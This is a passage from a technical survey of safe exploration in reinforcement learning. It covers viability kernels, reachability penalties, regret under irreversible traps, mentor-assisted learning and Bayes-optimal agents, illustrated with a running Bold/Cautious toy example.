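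Another version allows a small risk of failure and covers only a limited number of periods. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) counts a state as viable if some policy avoids failure for T periods with probability at least 1 − δ. It describes the remaining states as those where failure is unavoidable with high probability, which is a stronger claim than its definition supports. With δ = 5%, a state does not count as viable even if the best policy has a 90% chance of avoiding failure over those T periods.

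### Staying safe and getting back

Being able to avoid failure forever is different from being able to return to an earlier state, though people often confuse the two. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a toy model of a spaceship hovering above a planet whose gravity is stronger near the ground. The ship's height is modelled as five states, and state 5 is a crash. In state 4 the ship has not crashed but cannot avoid doing so. States 1, 2 and 3 form the kernel, the set of states from which the ship can avoid a crash forever. In state 3 only one action avoids a crash, and the ship can never climb back to states 1 and 2, so it has suffered an irreversible loss even though it can still avoid a crash forever.

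The opposite combination is possible too. If the modeller of version A counts every fall as a failure, the fallen agent has already failed, even though it is certain to return to Normal.

Return-based definitions of safety start from ergodicity, under which, as Moldovan and Abbeel put it informally, any mistake can eventually be forgiven. They do not require the agent to keep return certain, because most environments contain some very unlikely sequence of events that breaks the system, and a demand for certainty would rule out nearly every policy. Instead, they call a policy δ-safe if the agent, recalled at any time, could still get home with at least the chosen probability δ, the safety level. (This δ is a chance of success, whereas that of Eisele and colleagues is a chance of failure.)

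On this definition, safety is a property of a whole policy, not of a state or action. Take version B with Normal as home, a safety level of 90% and a recall late in the run. A policy that plays Bold ten times and Cautious from then on is safe, since the agent is still in Normal with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. With eleven Bold plays the probability falls to 89.5%, and the policy is unsafe. Both policies play Bold in Normal, so a list of forbidden actions could not allow one and rule out the other. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves all cases efficiently. They instead use a stricter condition that is easier to check but may also forbid some safe exploration.

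*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combines the two requirements. Its agent knows what its actions do but not which states are safe. It may enter a new state only if it can infer from nearby measurements that the state is safe, can reach it from states it has already judged safe, and can return to those states through safe ones. Without the last condition, the agent could enter a safe state that has no safe exit. This rule would forbid the spaceship from descending to state 3, even though the ship could stay there forever without crashing.

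How a return-based model classifies version C depends on how much return it demands. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of periods the agent takes to get from x to y. With γ = 1 this is the best chance of ever getting there, and with a lower γ it also penalises delay.

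| Version | Best chance of return to Normal | Return is possible | Return is certain | Reachability of Normal, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | 0.908 |
| B | 0 | No | No | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | Yes | No | 0.0099 |

C belongs with A if return only has to be possible, and with B if it has to be certain. The last column matches the share of value that the agent keeps after the fall, as calculated for the expected-value definition of existential catastrophe. They match because the agent earns nothing while fallen, so the fallen state has value only through the chance of returning to Normal. If the agent could earn something while fallen, the two measures would differ.

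Methods that learn reversibility from experience tend to measure how often the agent returns. One is the order-guessing classifier that Grinsztajn and colleagues use in *There Is No Turning Back*, and that Shaik and Venkataraman criticise. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes it as judging whether a move is more likely than its reverse. In version A, an agent that keeps playing Bold falls and gets up about equally often. In version C it almost never gets up, so the method should group C with B. *Learning to Undo* criticises the method's fixed time window for obscuring longer routes back. Only 41% of falls in version A end within five periods, so a five-period window would miss most recoveries. The method also applies one threshold to all states and actions, and that threshold needs retuning for each new environment.

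Checking whether a single state can still be reached does not measure how much the agent has lost. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent penalised for making its starting state unreachable gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, averages how much harder the agent has made it to reach each state. In one of their test environments, an agent has to push a box out of its way. It cannot restore the exact starting position whichever way it pushes, so the simpler penalty is the same for every route. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for pushing the box into a corner, because that puts more states out of reach.

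But relative reachability counts all states equally, regardless of their value. In version B, with γ = 1 and only two states, the fall removes access to one state and scores 1/2. If the modeller divides Normal into 99 states among which the agent can move freely, the same fall scores 99/100, although the agent has lost no more than before.

The result also depends on what the modeller compares the present with. Krakovna and colleagues describe a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent that must preserve that state has an incentive to take the sushi away. If the modeller instead compares the present with a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of the belt may then put it back to break, because it would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and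 colleagues avoid both results by comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

### When no state is safe

In the running example the kernel always contains Normal, because Cautious carries no risk. Suppose instead that Cautious has a 0.1% chance per period of causing the permanent fall of version B. The agent's chance of lasting t periods is then at most 0.999ᵗ, which tends to zero, so failure is certain in the long run. The first pass of the elimination removes Normal, because no action is sure to keep the agent out of the failure set, which leaves the kernel empty.

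The probability of ever failing is then 1 under every policy, so it can't be used to rank them. It doesn't distinguish always playing Cautious, which keeps the agent going for 1,000 periods on average, from always playing Bold, which keeps it going for only 100. Expected discounted reward still does, since at γ = 0.99 it is 91 for Cautious and 75 for Bold.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a general result behind this. They consider a system with continuous dynamics that random disturbances push around. The disturbances come from a known bounded set and can fall arbitrarily close to any point in it, and the set of safe states is closed and bounded. Under these conditions, some state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a region that no disturbance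 can push the system out of. Their system has no actions, so the theorem applies to one fixed policy at a time. A policy under which the system is never completely secure anywhere will therefore fail with certainty, however small the risk in each period. (A hazard that shrinks fast enough over time is a different case.)

If such a secure region exists, minimising the probability of ever failing can require taking extreme risks. Suppose the agent has a third action, Build, with a 1% chance of leading to a haven where nothing can go wrong and a 99% chance of causing the permanent fall. Playing Build at once gives a 1% chance of surviving forever, while playing Cautious forever gives no chance. An agent using this criterion would therefore choose Build, even though Cautious would bring an average of a thousand good periods before the fall.

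One remedy is to use a finite horizon. Eisele and colleagues do this because, they note, unbounded random disturbances rule out any statement about an infinite one. With T = 100 and δ = 10%, Normal is viable again because the agent survives with probability 90.5% if it plays Cautious, though only 36.6% if it plays Bold. With T = 1,000, even Cautious gives a survival probability of only 37%, so the kernel is empty again. Whether any state counts as safe therefore depends on the modeller's choice of T and δ.

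Greaves's requirement that extinction be *premature* solves a similar problem. If extinction at any date counted as a failure, no state would be viable. A modeller can express the requirement by including the date in the state and counting extinction as a failure only before a certain year. Policies then differ again in their probability of failure, although the strict kernel is still empty if every action carries some hazard. The deadline also means that extinction a day before it counts in full, while extinction a day after it doesn't count at all. Greaves's expected-value definition avoids this by measuring how much of the future an event removes.

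Tan and colleagues suggest another response, which is that if no state is safe, the modeller has made the failure set too large and should reconsider it. That is sensible advice for designing a robot but would be odd advice about extinction, since people cannot make extinction acceptable by redefining failure. Massiani and colleagues say instead that their definition of safety does not suit systems with no safe states, and recommend capping the risk at some positive level.

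### The modeller chooses the failures

Heim and colleagues say that the modeller can define the failure set arbitrarily. Value enters the model only through that choice. In one example in *Safe Value Functions*, a satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. Its operators might well prefer one outcome to the other, but the kernel does not distinguish between them.

Avoiding failure also does not guarantee a good outcome. Suppose the agent in version B can enter another absorbing state, Stagnation, which yields a reward of 0.01 per period forever. At γ = 0.99, Stagnation is worth 1, compared with 100 for Normal. Entering it removes 99% of the expected value of the future, enough for an existential catastrophe at either of Greaves's thresholds. If the failure set contains only the fallen state, however, an agent in Stagnation is viable and will never fail. Similarly, a permanent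 dictatorship belongs to the kernel if the modeller lists only extinction as a failure. The modeller can add Stagnation to the failure set, but the model then treats it as no better than the fall.

Heim and colleagues grade the states inside the kernel by counting the actions that keep the system there. The count measures how much room for error the agent has. It would not distinguish a good future from a bad one that is equally easy to sustain.

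### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Many engineers prefer to subtract a large penalty for failure from the reward instead of forbidding failure outright. Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty can be as effective as an absolute prohibition. Above some threshold p*, every policy that maximises reward minus penalties avoids failure from every state in the kernel, and earns as much reward there as any policy that obeys the prohibition. Raising the penalty further changes nothing inside the kernel, because these policies never incur it there.

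The theorem holds when the dynamics are deterministic, rewards are bounded, future rewards are discounted, and there is a limit T_f on how long the agent can postpone failure once it has left the kernel. Bounded rewards and discounting limit the total reward the agent could gain after leaving, so a large enough finite penalty can exceed it. In this model, a finite loss of that size is uncompensable in practice, because no available sequence of rewards can make up for it.

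The limit on postponement matters because the agent discounts the penalty as well. A penalty p that arrives T_f periods from now weighs only pγ^(T_f) in today's decision, so the penalty needed grows exponentially with the delay. Thomas and colleagues derive a simple bound for a penalty C that the agent pays in every period after failing:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards, and H is the longest possible delay before failure. With rewards between 1 and 1.5 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 9 for a delay of 300 periods, 75 for 500 periods and 11,600 for 1,000. A penalty large enough to stop a car from crashing could be far too small to deter a step whose fatal consequences come much later. Massiani and colleagues conclude that when one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. Penalising the point of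 no return itself would remove the delay, but the modeller would first have to know where that point is.

Badly chosen rewards also raise the threshold. In the satellite example, Massiani and colleagues first gave a reward of 1 only for reaching a stable orbit, and any penalty above zero was enough. They then rewarded the satellite for being near the right height at any speed, so it could collect rewards on its way to an unavoidable failure. This raised the threshold to 111.

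A finite penalty can work outside the theorem's conditions too. Version B involves chance, but it has a completely safe action. At γ = 0.99, the agent prefers Cautious even without a penalty. At γ = 0.8, Bold is worth 7.2 and Cautious 5, and a one-time penalty of more than 57.5 for falling makes the agent prefer Cautious.

The equivalence fails if the prohibition allows some risk, as a cost budget does. The best policy may then have to mix safe and unsafe actions at random. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which only one penalty makes the right mixture optimal, and at that penalty every other mixture, including one that is certain to fail, is equally good. If every action carries a hazard, no safe policy exists. Raising the penalty then makes the agent give up more and more reward for smaller and smaller reductions in discounted risk, and Massiani and colleagues expect penalties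 to do harm in that case.

The exact result also fails under a common training technique. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that get a bonus for keeping their choices random, which helps them explore. Such an agent gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones, so no finite penalty reproduces the prohibition exactly. A large enough penalty can bring the agent's behavior as close to the prohibition as the designer likes, and above a finite threshold the agent's most probable action in each state is a safe one. The bonus also tends to keep the agent away from the edge of the kernel, where fewer actions avoid failure. In the paper's experiments, this made the agent more robust when noise disturbed its actions.

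### How well current methods find the kernel

Elimination needs a model of the dynamics, and the computation it requires grows quickly with the number of variables. Recent methods therefore estimate the kernel from data. For each pass of the elimination, Wang and Zhang train a neural network on recorded behaviour, without further trial and error. They tested the method with 200,000 recorded steps from a simulated car that drives at constant speed and has to steer around a circular obstacle. For comparison, they computed the kernel numerically from the known dynamics.

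| Method | Overlap with the reference kernel | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang's method | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FVI, which uses the known dynamics | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 seconds |
| FISOR, which learns from the same data | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |

The overlap gives both kinds of error similar weight, which makes little sense if failure is irreversible. An agent loses some freedom if it judges a safe state unsafe, but it can fail permanently if it judges a doomed state safe. If the second error counts for more, FISOR did best, despite having the lowest overlap.

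Wang and Zhang also ran their method on 17 simulated robot and driving tasks. It kept the penalty for safety violations within the permitted limit on every task, and its average penalty, 3% to 4% of the limit, was the lowest of the methods they compared. However, an agent that started in the true kernel and stayed there would have had no violations.

The agent may also fail while it is still learning where the kernel is. In Heim and colleagues' method, the agent learns the safety measure by trying actions, some of which end in failure. They recommend this for systems where failures are costly but not critical. Eisele and colleagues reduce such failures by having the agent learn a model of its environment from initial data and practise inside the model. A filter then replaces any action that might lead to failure, or into regions where the model is unreliable, with the nearest acceptable one.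 This cut failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with the other methods they tested. In a task where a cart balances a pole while moving to a target, the agent failed at most once in each training run. They name as a limitation that the region the agent knew well expanded much less on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables.

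## Regret and trap states

Control theorists usually compute the viability kernel from known dynamics, or let the agent fail a few times while it learns them. Learning theorists ask how much an agent loses because it does not know its environment at the start. They measure the loss as regret, the gap between what a reference policy would have earned and what the agent earned. Over T periods it is

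Regret(T) = E[r₁* + … + r_T*] − E[r₁ + … + r_T]

The starred rewards are those of the reference policy, usually the best policy for that environment. An agent cannot avoid all regret, because it has to try actions to learn which ones work. Learning theorists therefore aim for sublinear regret, where average regret per period tends to zero as T grows. If regret is 2√T, for example, the average is 0.2 after 100 periods and 0.002 after a million.

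### Why the usual guarantees assume recovery

An agent that learns by trial and error can have sublinear regret only if the loss from its errors is limited. Many guarantees express that limit through the diameter of the MDP. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (2020) takes the shortest expected time to get from each state to each other state, and defines the diameter as the longest of these times. In version A of the running example, the diameter is 100 periods, because Bold takes 100 periods on average to cause a fall and the return takes 10. If the chance of return were one in a million each period, the diameter would be a million periods. In versions B and C it is infinite, so a bound that grows with the diameter guarantees nothing.

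Researchers sometimes rule out traps, reset the agent periodically, or divide time into episodes and judge the agent's performance in each one, taking earlier events as given. Kosoy argues in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that none of these approaches is acceptable for a spaceship or a surgical robot, unless a simulation is good enough to train the agent safely.

Even without traps, an agent may take a very long time to learn. Kosoy's later essay *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a terminal that gives a reward only after the agent types the right password, one binary digit at a time. A wrong password sends the agent back to the beginning, so no mistake is permanent. If the password has 20 digits, an agent that knows it needs 20 steps, while one that doesn't has about a million possibilities to try, which takes over ten million steps on average. Until the agent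 finds the password, its regret grows as fast as if it had fallen into a trap.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues use a small example called "Heaven or Hell" to show why an agent needs some assumption about its environment. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. It risks missing Heaven if it never tries an action and ending up in Hell if it does.

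Suppose Heaven pays 1 per period from the second period on, and Hell pays 0. In one possible world action *a* leads to Heaven, and in the other action *b* does. If the agent chooses *a* with probability q, its expected regret is (1 − q)(T − 1) in the first world and q(T − 1) in the second. These add up to T − 1, so even if the agent randomizes, its expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2 in one of the worlds. The agent learns which world it is in as soon as it acts, but by then it cannot use the information.

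Learning theorists call a set of possible environments learnable if an agent's average regret can tend to zero over time in every one of them. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the two worlds of Heaven or Hell as a standard example of an unlearnable set.

Versions A and B are a less obvious pair of this kind. In version A, an agent that always plays Bold in Normal earns 1.5 per period for 100 periods on average and then nothing for 10, or about 1.36 per period overall, so Bold beats Cautious in the long run. In version B, Cautious is the best long-run policy. An agent that does not know which version it is in sees the same things in both until it first falls. If it plays Bold often enough to do well in A, it will fall for good in B, but if it plays Bold rarely enough to be safe in B, it gives up about 0.36 per period in A. Its regret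 therefore grows in proportion to T in at least one version.

Even a small probability of entering a trap makes regret grow this way. If an agent enters a trap early on with probability p, and from then on earns 1 less per period than the reference policy, its expected regret is about pT, so its average regret per period never falls below about p, however large T is. In version B, an agent that plays Bold once and Cautious ever after expects to earn 1.5 + 0.99(T − 1), while one that always plays Cautious earns T. The regret is therefore 0.01T − 0.51, which is about 9.5 over 1,000 periods and about 10,000 over a million. In version A, the same gamble has a 1% chance of losing about ten periods' reward, however large T is. The expected loss is about 0.1, which is less than the 0.5 that Bold adds.

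The regret pT grows in proportion to T only if p stays fixed. If the agent knows T in advance and limits p, its chance of entering a trap, to 1/√T, this part of its regret is about √T. An agent with a longer horizon must therefore be more careful.

Regret also counts some traps that the viability kernel misses. An agent stuck in Stagnation, which pays 0.01 per period forever, falls another 0.99 behind Cautious each period, whether or not the modeller has declared Stagnation a failure.

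### What the agent is compared with

Whether regret includes the loss from a trap depends on which states the reference policy visits. Suppose the reference policy is Cautious and the agent plays Bold in version B. We could measure regret against what Cautious would have earned in the agent's current state, or against what it would have earned if it had been acting from the start. We could also compare the two policies' total future rewards, starting from the agent's current state.

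| What we compare | Gap while the agent plays Bold in Normal | Gap after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Reward this period, both in the agent's state | −0.5 | 0 |
| Discounted future reward, both from the agent's state, γ = 0.99 | 24.6 | 0 |
| Reward this period, each policy in its own state | −0.5 | 1 |

If both policies are judged in the agent's state, the gap between them is zero once the agent is in Hell, because Cautious earns nothing there either. Plaut and colleagues point out that this comparison counts an agent in Hell as a success. They instead start the mentor and the agent in the same state and let each follow its own path. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the regret is T − 1.

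The difference is large in the running example. Over 1,000 periods, an agent that always plays Bold spends about 100 periods in Normal and earns about 150. The reference policy, Cautious, earns 1,000 on its own trajectory, so the regret is 850. In the states the agent visited, Cautious would have earned only 100, so the regret is −50 and the agent seems to have done better than the reference policy.

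Plaut and colleagues prove their main result by splitting regret into two parts. One part measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and the other how much worse its actions are in the states it visits. For the Bold agent the first part is 900 and the second is −50, so measuring only the second would miss the entire loss from the fall.

Letting the reference policy follow its own trajectory does not help if that policy is reckless. If the mentor plays Bold in version B, an agent that copies it also falls, yet has zero regret.

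### Agents that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues study asymptotic optimality, which compares an agent's future reward with the best achievable from its current position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to zero with probability 1 in every environment that a computer could simulate. The weak version requires only the average gap to tend to zero. An agent in a trap meets either standard, since no other agent could do better from there. Sublinear regret is much harder to achieve, because the agent must eventually do as well as was possible from the beginning.

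Even the easier standard is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent causes every event either to happen or to become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to. They call the second outcome incapacitation, and compare it to a mental hospital taking away patients' pens. The theorem assumes that the true environment has no Heaven, which means the agent can't stay close to the maximum reward forever. Version B satisfies this assumption because Cautious never earns the maximum of 1.5, and Bold earns it only until the fall.

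The proof starts with an agent that tries some course of action a finite number of times, say nine, and then gives it up. Cohen and colleagues construct a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the tenth try, after which every reward is the maximum. Nothing the agent has seen rules out this environment, and an agent that never makes the tenth try isn't asymptotically optimal in it. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore keep trying every course of action for as long as the opportunity keeps arising. If each try has at least some fixed probability of destroying the agent, the agent survives them all with probability zero, as in version B, where it plays Bold until it falls.

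A slightly weaker result holds for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent. The opportunity for the event may still arise, but too rarely to make up a fixed share of the agent's life.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle the question.

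The theorem applies to agents that have to do well in every computable environment, including strange ones where Heaven appears after the tenth identical jump. An agent can avoid the result if it is allowed to rule out some environments, or if someone else can tell it which experiments are safe.

### Learning with help

Kosoy studies an agent that can hand over any decision to an advisor. The advisor's action affects the world just as the agent's own would, and the agent sees both the action and its result. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that lowers the value achievable in the long run, and that in every state it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than some fixed ε.

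In version B, such an advisor never plays Bold, because each play has a 1% chance of leaving Normal and so destroys 1% of the long-run value. In version A, the advisor plays Bold some of the time, because Bold is the best action there. The agent can therefore learn which version it is in by watching the advisor, without the risk of trying Bold itself. Suppose the agent starts out thinking A and B equally likely, and knows that in version A the advisor would play Bold at least 10% of the time. If it sees the advisor play Bold even once, it knows that it is in A. After 44 decisions without Bold, the probability of A is below 1%.

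Kosoy's algorithm starts from a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. It repeats these steps:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, according to how probable each one now is, and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis for a while.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise it hands the decision to the advisor.
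3. It updates the probabilities after each observation, and deletes any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

The last step lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, one far-fetched hypothesis could keep the agent asking for help forever. The threshold falls as γ approaches 1, so an agent with a longer horizon takes smaller risks of this kind.

Kosoy proves that regret, as a share of the maximum possible reward, is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4). This bound tightens slowly, since dividing it by 10 requires dividing 1 − γ by 10,000. The constant also grows somewhat faster than the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5. Still, the agent can do far better than its advisor. For example, if every action is safe, an advisor that acts at random meets both of Kosoy's conditions, even though an agent that always deferred to it would do badly.

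In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) give the learner a different kind of help. It can request a rollout, which is a trial run of a policy it specifies. For a large class of environments with irreversible transitions, they prove that regret grows at most in proportion to √T, while the number of steps in the requested rollouts grows only like log T. They also report that the method outperformed two standard algorithms, R-Max and UCRL, on small grid worlds. Plaut and colleagues note that the bound depends on the particular environment, so it does not give a single worst-case figure for all environments.

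Both results assume a finite number of states, and both bounds grow with that number. Given enough time, the agent could ask about every state. Plaut and colleagues argue that an agent in the real world probably never meets exactly the same state twice, so they allow infinitely many states and let the agent apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. They describe each state by n numbers. They assume that if the agent uses the mentor's action from a nearby state, the probabilities of what happens next differ from those under the right action by at most a constant times the distance between the two states. For example, if a mentor has judged a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the agent can use that judgement for a 3.1 mm spot.

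The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm in the background. It takes the action the algorithm proposes if the mentor has recommended that action in a state close enough to the current one. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. As T grows, the two states must be closer for the agent to act without asking. The agent also occasionally queries the mentor at random to train the background algorithm.

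A fixed p makes regret grow like pT, and the proof applies the same reasoning to a chance that shrinks. Plaut and colleagues first show that the agent's total additional chance of a catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, tends to zero as T grows. The chance of surviving every round is also an objective in its own right. The agent never observes rewards, so its behaviour does not depend on which outcomes count as catastrophes. The guarantee therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that fits the similarity assumption, including one that counts moving into worse states than the mentor's as a catastrophe. Such a move reduces reward by at most 1 per period, or T in total, so regret is at most about T times a chance that tends to zero, which is sublinear in T.

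| Result | What the helper provides | Limits on the states | Growth of regret | Growth of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | A safe action, sometimes the best one | Finitely many | H^(3/4), where H = 1/(1 − γ) | H^(1/4) |
| Maillard and colleagues | Trial runs of the learner's policies | Finitely many | √T | log T |
| Plaut and colleagues | The mentor's own action, good or bad | Infinitely many, described by n numbers | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

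With infinitely many states, learning can be extremely slow. To halve the bound on its average regret, the agent needs a horizon 16 times as long if one number describes the state, and about four million times as long if ten numbers do. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also relies on a perfect measure of how similar two states are, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem.

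The guarantees also measure the agent against different benchmarks. Kosoy compares it with the best possible policy, but requires an advisor who never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues allow any mentor, but guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as that mentor. For novel catastrophes, the second guarantee may be more realistic, since it is hard to see who could know in advance which steps are safe. It is also less reassuring, because the agent can fall into traps that the mentor doesn't recognize.

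Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by deferring to a mentor. It defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring, even in environments with no simple description in terms of states. Plaut and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees of this type measure the agent's performance from wherever its past errors have left it. Mentee's safety therefore depends on a mentor that can be trusted not to cause a disaster.

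### Acting on a prior instead

An agent without a helper can still start from a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in, and choose the policy with the highest expected reward under that prior. Such a policy is called Bayes-optimal.

Kosoy uses a version of Heaven or Hell to show that an agent cannot learn every computable environment, because some of them differ only in which action leads into the trap. The real world has many such irreversible steps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that other agents create them, because if they can't forget what the agent did, the agent can never return to the earlier state of the world.

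Kosoy argues for Bayes-optimality because it still makes sense when sublinear regret is impossible. Nothing is lost by using it when sublinear regret is possible. A theorem in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states that if a countable set of environments is learnable and the prior gives each one nonzero probability, then Bayes-optimal policies learn all of them as the discount factor tends to 1.

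An agent may not know whether it is in version A or version B. At γ = 0.99, playing Cautious is worth 100 in both, while playing Bold is worth 137.5 in A and 75.4 in B. The agent should therefore play Bold if it thinks B is less than about 60% likely. At γ = 0.999, that threshold drops to about 30%, because a permanent fall is worse when future rewards count for more.

A Bayes-optimal agent can also decide that it has explored enough. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with γ = 0.9 that can always get a reward of 0.5, or try an alternative that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. On a scale where getting 1 forever is worth 1, trying the alternative once at the start is worth 0.59, and never trying it is worth 0.5. If the agent tries it in period 100 and gets 0, the probability that the date never comes rises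 to 99%, and any further attempt is worth less than 0.46. The agent then stops trying, which an asymptotically optimal agent could never do. Cohen and colleagues think stopping is reasonable, given how exploration ends for asymptotically optimal agents.

A serious objection is that the agent's choice now depends heavily on its prior. At γ = 0.99, an agent that puts the probability of version B at 59% plays Bold, and one that puts it at 61% plays Cautious. The Cautious agent never sees a fall, so it never learns whether a fall is permanent, and the Bold agent learns this only after falling. In ordinary learning theory, a poor prior is tolerable because evidence eventually outweighs it, but with traps the evidence may come too late.

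Kosoy raises a related objection in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over the universes in its prior, but we observe only one universe, and it is not clear why the agent should do especially well in that one. She therefore wants guarantees that hold in each environment separately, but traps rule out such guarantees.

The true environment may also be missing from the prior. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent whose observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a large reward if it keeps choosing the worse action until a certain date. The date passes without a reward, and a new message arrives with an apology and another promise. The true environment makes false promises forever, but the agent's prior doesn't include it. With an unfortunate prior, a Bayes-optimal agent keeps obeying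 and loses a substantial part of its lifetime reward, even though no environment it considers possible contains a trap.

Traps also make Bayes-optimal behaviour harder to approximate. An agent can approximate it efficiently if the possible environments are MDPs with few states and no traps. Once traps are allowed, even the approximation is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests looking for the best approximation that an efficient algorithm could achieve.

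It also suggests lowering the target. In a proposal called the Expanding Safety Envelope, the agent starts with some actions it knows to be safe, and exploring them may reveal that others are safe too. Its performance is then compared with that of the best policy it could have discovered this way. An agent that knows only that Cautious is safe would learn nothing about Bold from playing Cautious. It would play Cautious forever and count as fully successful, even if it was in version A and giving up 0.36 per period.

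### What a trap can cost

If the reward in each period is bounded, so is the loss from a trap. An agent that plays Cautious loses at most T over T periods if it falls from Normal. With discounting, it loses at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Whether a given risk of permanent loss is worth taking therefore depends on the discount factor.

In version B, always playing Cautious gives an expected discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ), and always playing Bold gives 1.5/(1 − 0.99γ). Playing Bold once instead of Cautious adds 0.5 to the agent's immediate reward but creates a 1% chance of losing all reward from the next period on. If the agent would play Cautious in every later period, that risk lowers its expected discounted reward by 0.01γ/(1 − γ).

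| γ | Cautious forever | Bold forever | Expected cost of one play of Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 13.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 25.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50.3 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 75.4 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 136.5 | 9.99 |

The cost reaches 0.5 at γ = 50/51, or about 0.98. For smaller γ, playing Bold until the fall is the optimal policy and has zero regret. At both γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, the fall is permanent and comes after 100 periods on average.

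If γ = 0.95 represents a 5% chance each period that everything stops, the agent has only a 16% chance of ever spending a period in the fallen state, so taking the risk is reasonable. If γ instead represents a preference for earlier rewards, the agent will certainly fall eventually and then earn nothing forever, yet Bold is still optimal in the model.

A finite horizon without discounting has a similar effect near the end. With many periods left, the agent in version B should play Cautious. But once the remaining periods are worth less than 50, a 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of less than half a unit, so Bold becomes the better action. The best policy plays Bold in the last 41 periods and has a 34% chance of causing a permanent fall. This fall matters little if the world ends at the horizon, but if the modeller only stops counting there, the optimal policy takes a large risk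 with everything that comes later.

Regret measures only losses that the reference policy would have avoided. An agent that starts in the fallen state of version B has zero regret, because no policy could earn anything there. If we remove Cautious from version B, leaving only Bold, the agent is certain to fall but still has zero regret. Greaves's expected-value definition of existential catastrophe counts the loss whether or not anybody could have prevented it. An asteroid that wiped out humanity and that nobody could have deflected would be an existential catastrophe with zero regret.

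## Regret with unbounded losses

An agent that falls into a trap loses at most the reward it would have earned by staying out. Liaw and Plaut study a model with no traps but no limit on the loss from a single action. An agent in this model can have infinite expected regret after one round, so it has to learn when not to experiment.

### Acting or abstaining

The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations but may fail badly in others, such as a driving policy learned only on dry roads. In each of T rounds, it sees an input x, a list of n numbers describing the situation. It can commit, which means following the policy, or abstain, which always earns 0. Committing can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut cap gains but not losses because a single action can be catastrophic but rarely brings an arbitrarily large benefit.

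An input's distance from the origin, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar it is. Committing at the origin earns a positive reward, and the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the agent can't lose more than Ld at distance d. Inputs are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution, whatever the agent did before. If the agent commits, it sees its reward with random noise added. If it abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

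The agent has no mentor. Liaw and Plaut expect that people will not be able to supervise every deployed system, and that some systems will have to act safely before help arrives.

### Two impossibility theorems

The first theorem concerns agents that explore without considering how unfamiliar the input is. Suppose committing earns 1 − L‖x‖. The agent should abstain far from the origin, where committing gives it a regret of L‖x‖ − 1. An agent that always commits in the first round therefore has an expected regret of at least L times the input's average distance from the origin, minus 1. If that average is infinite, so is the expected regret.

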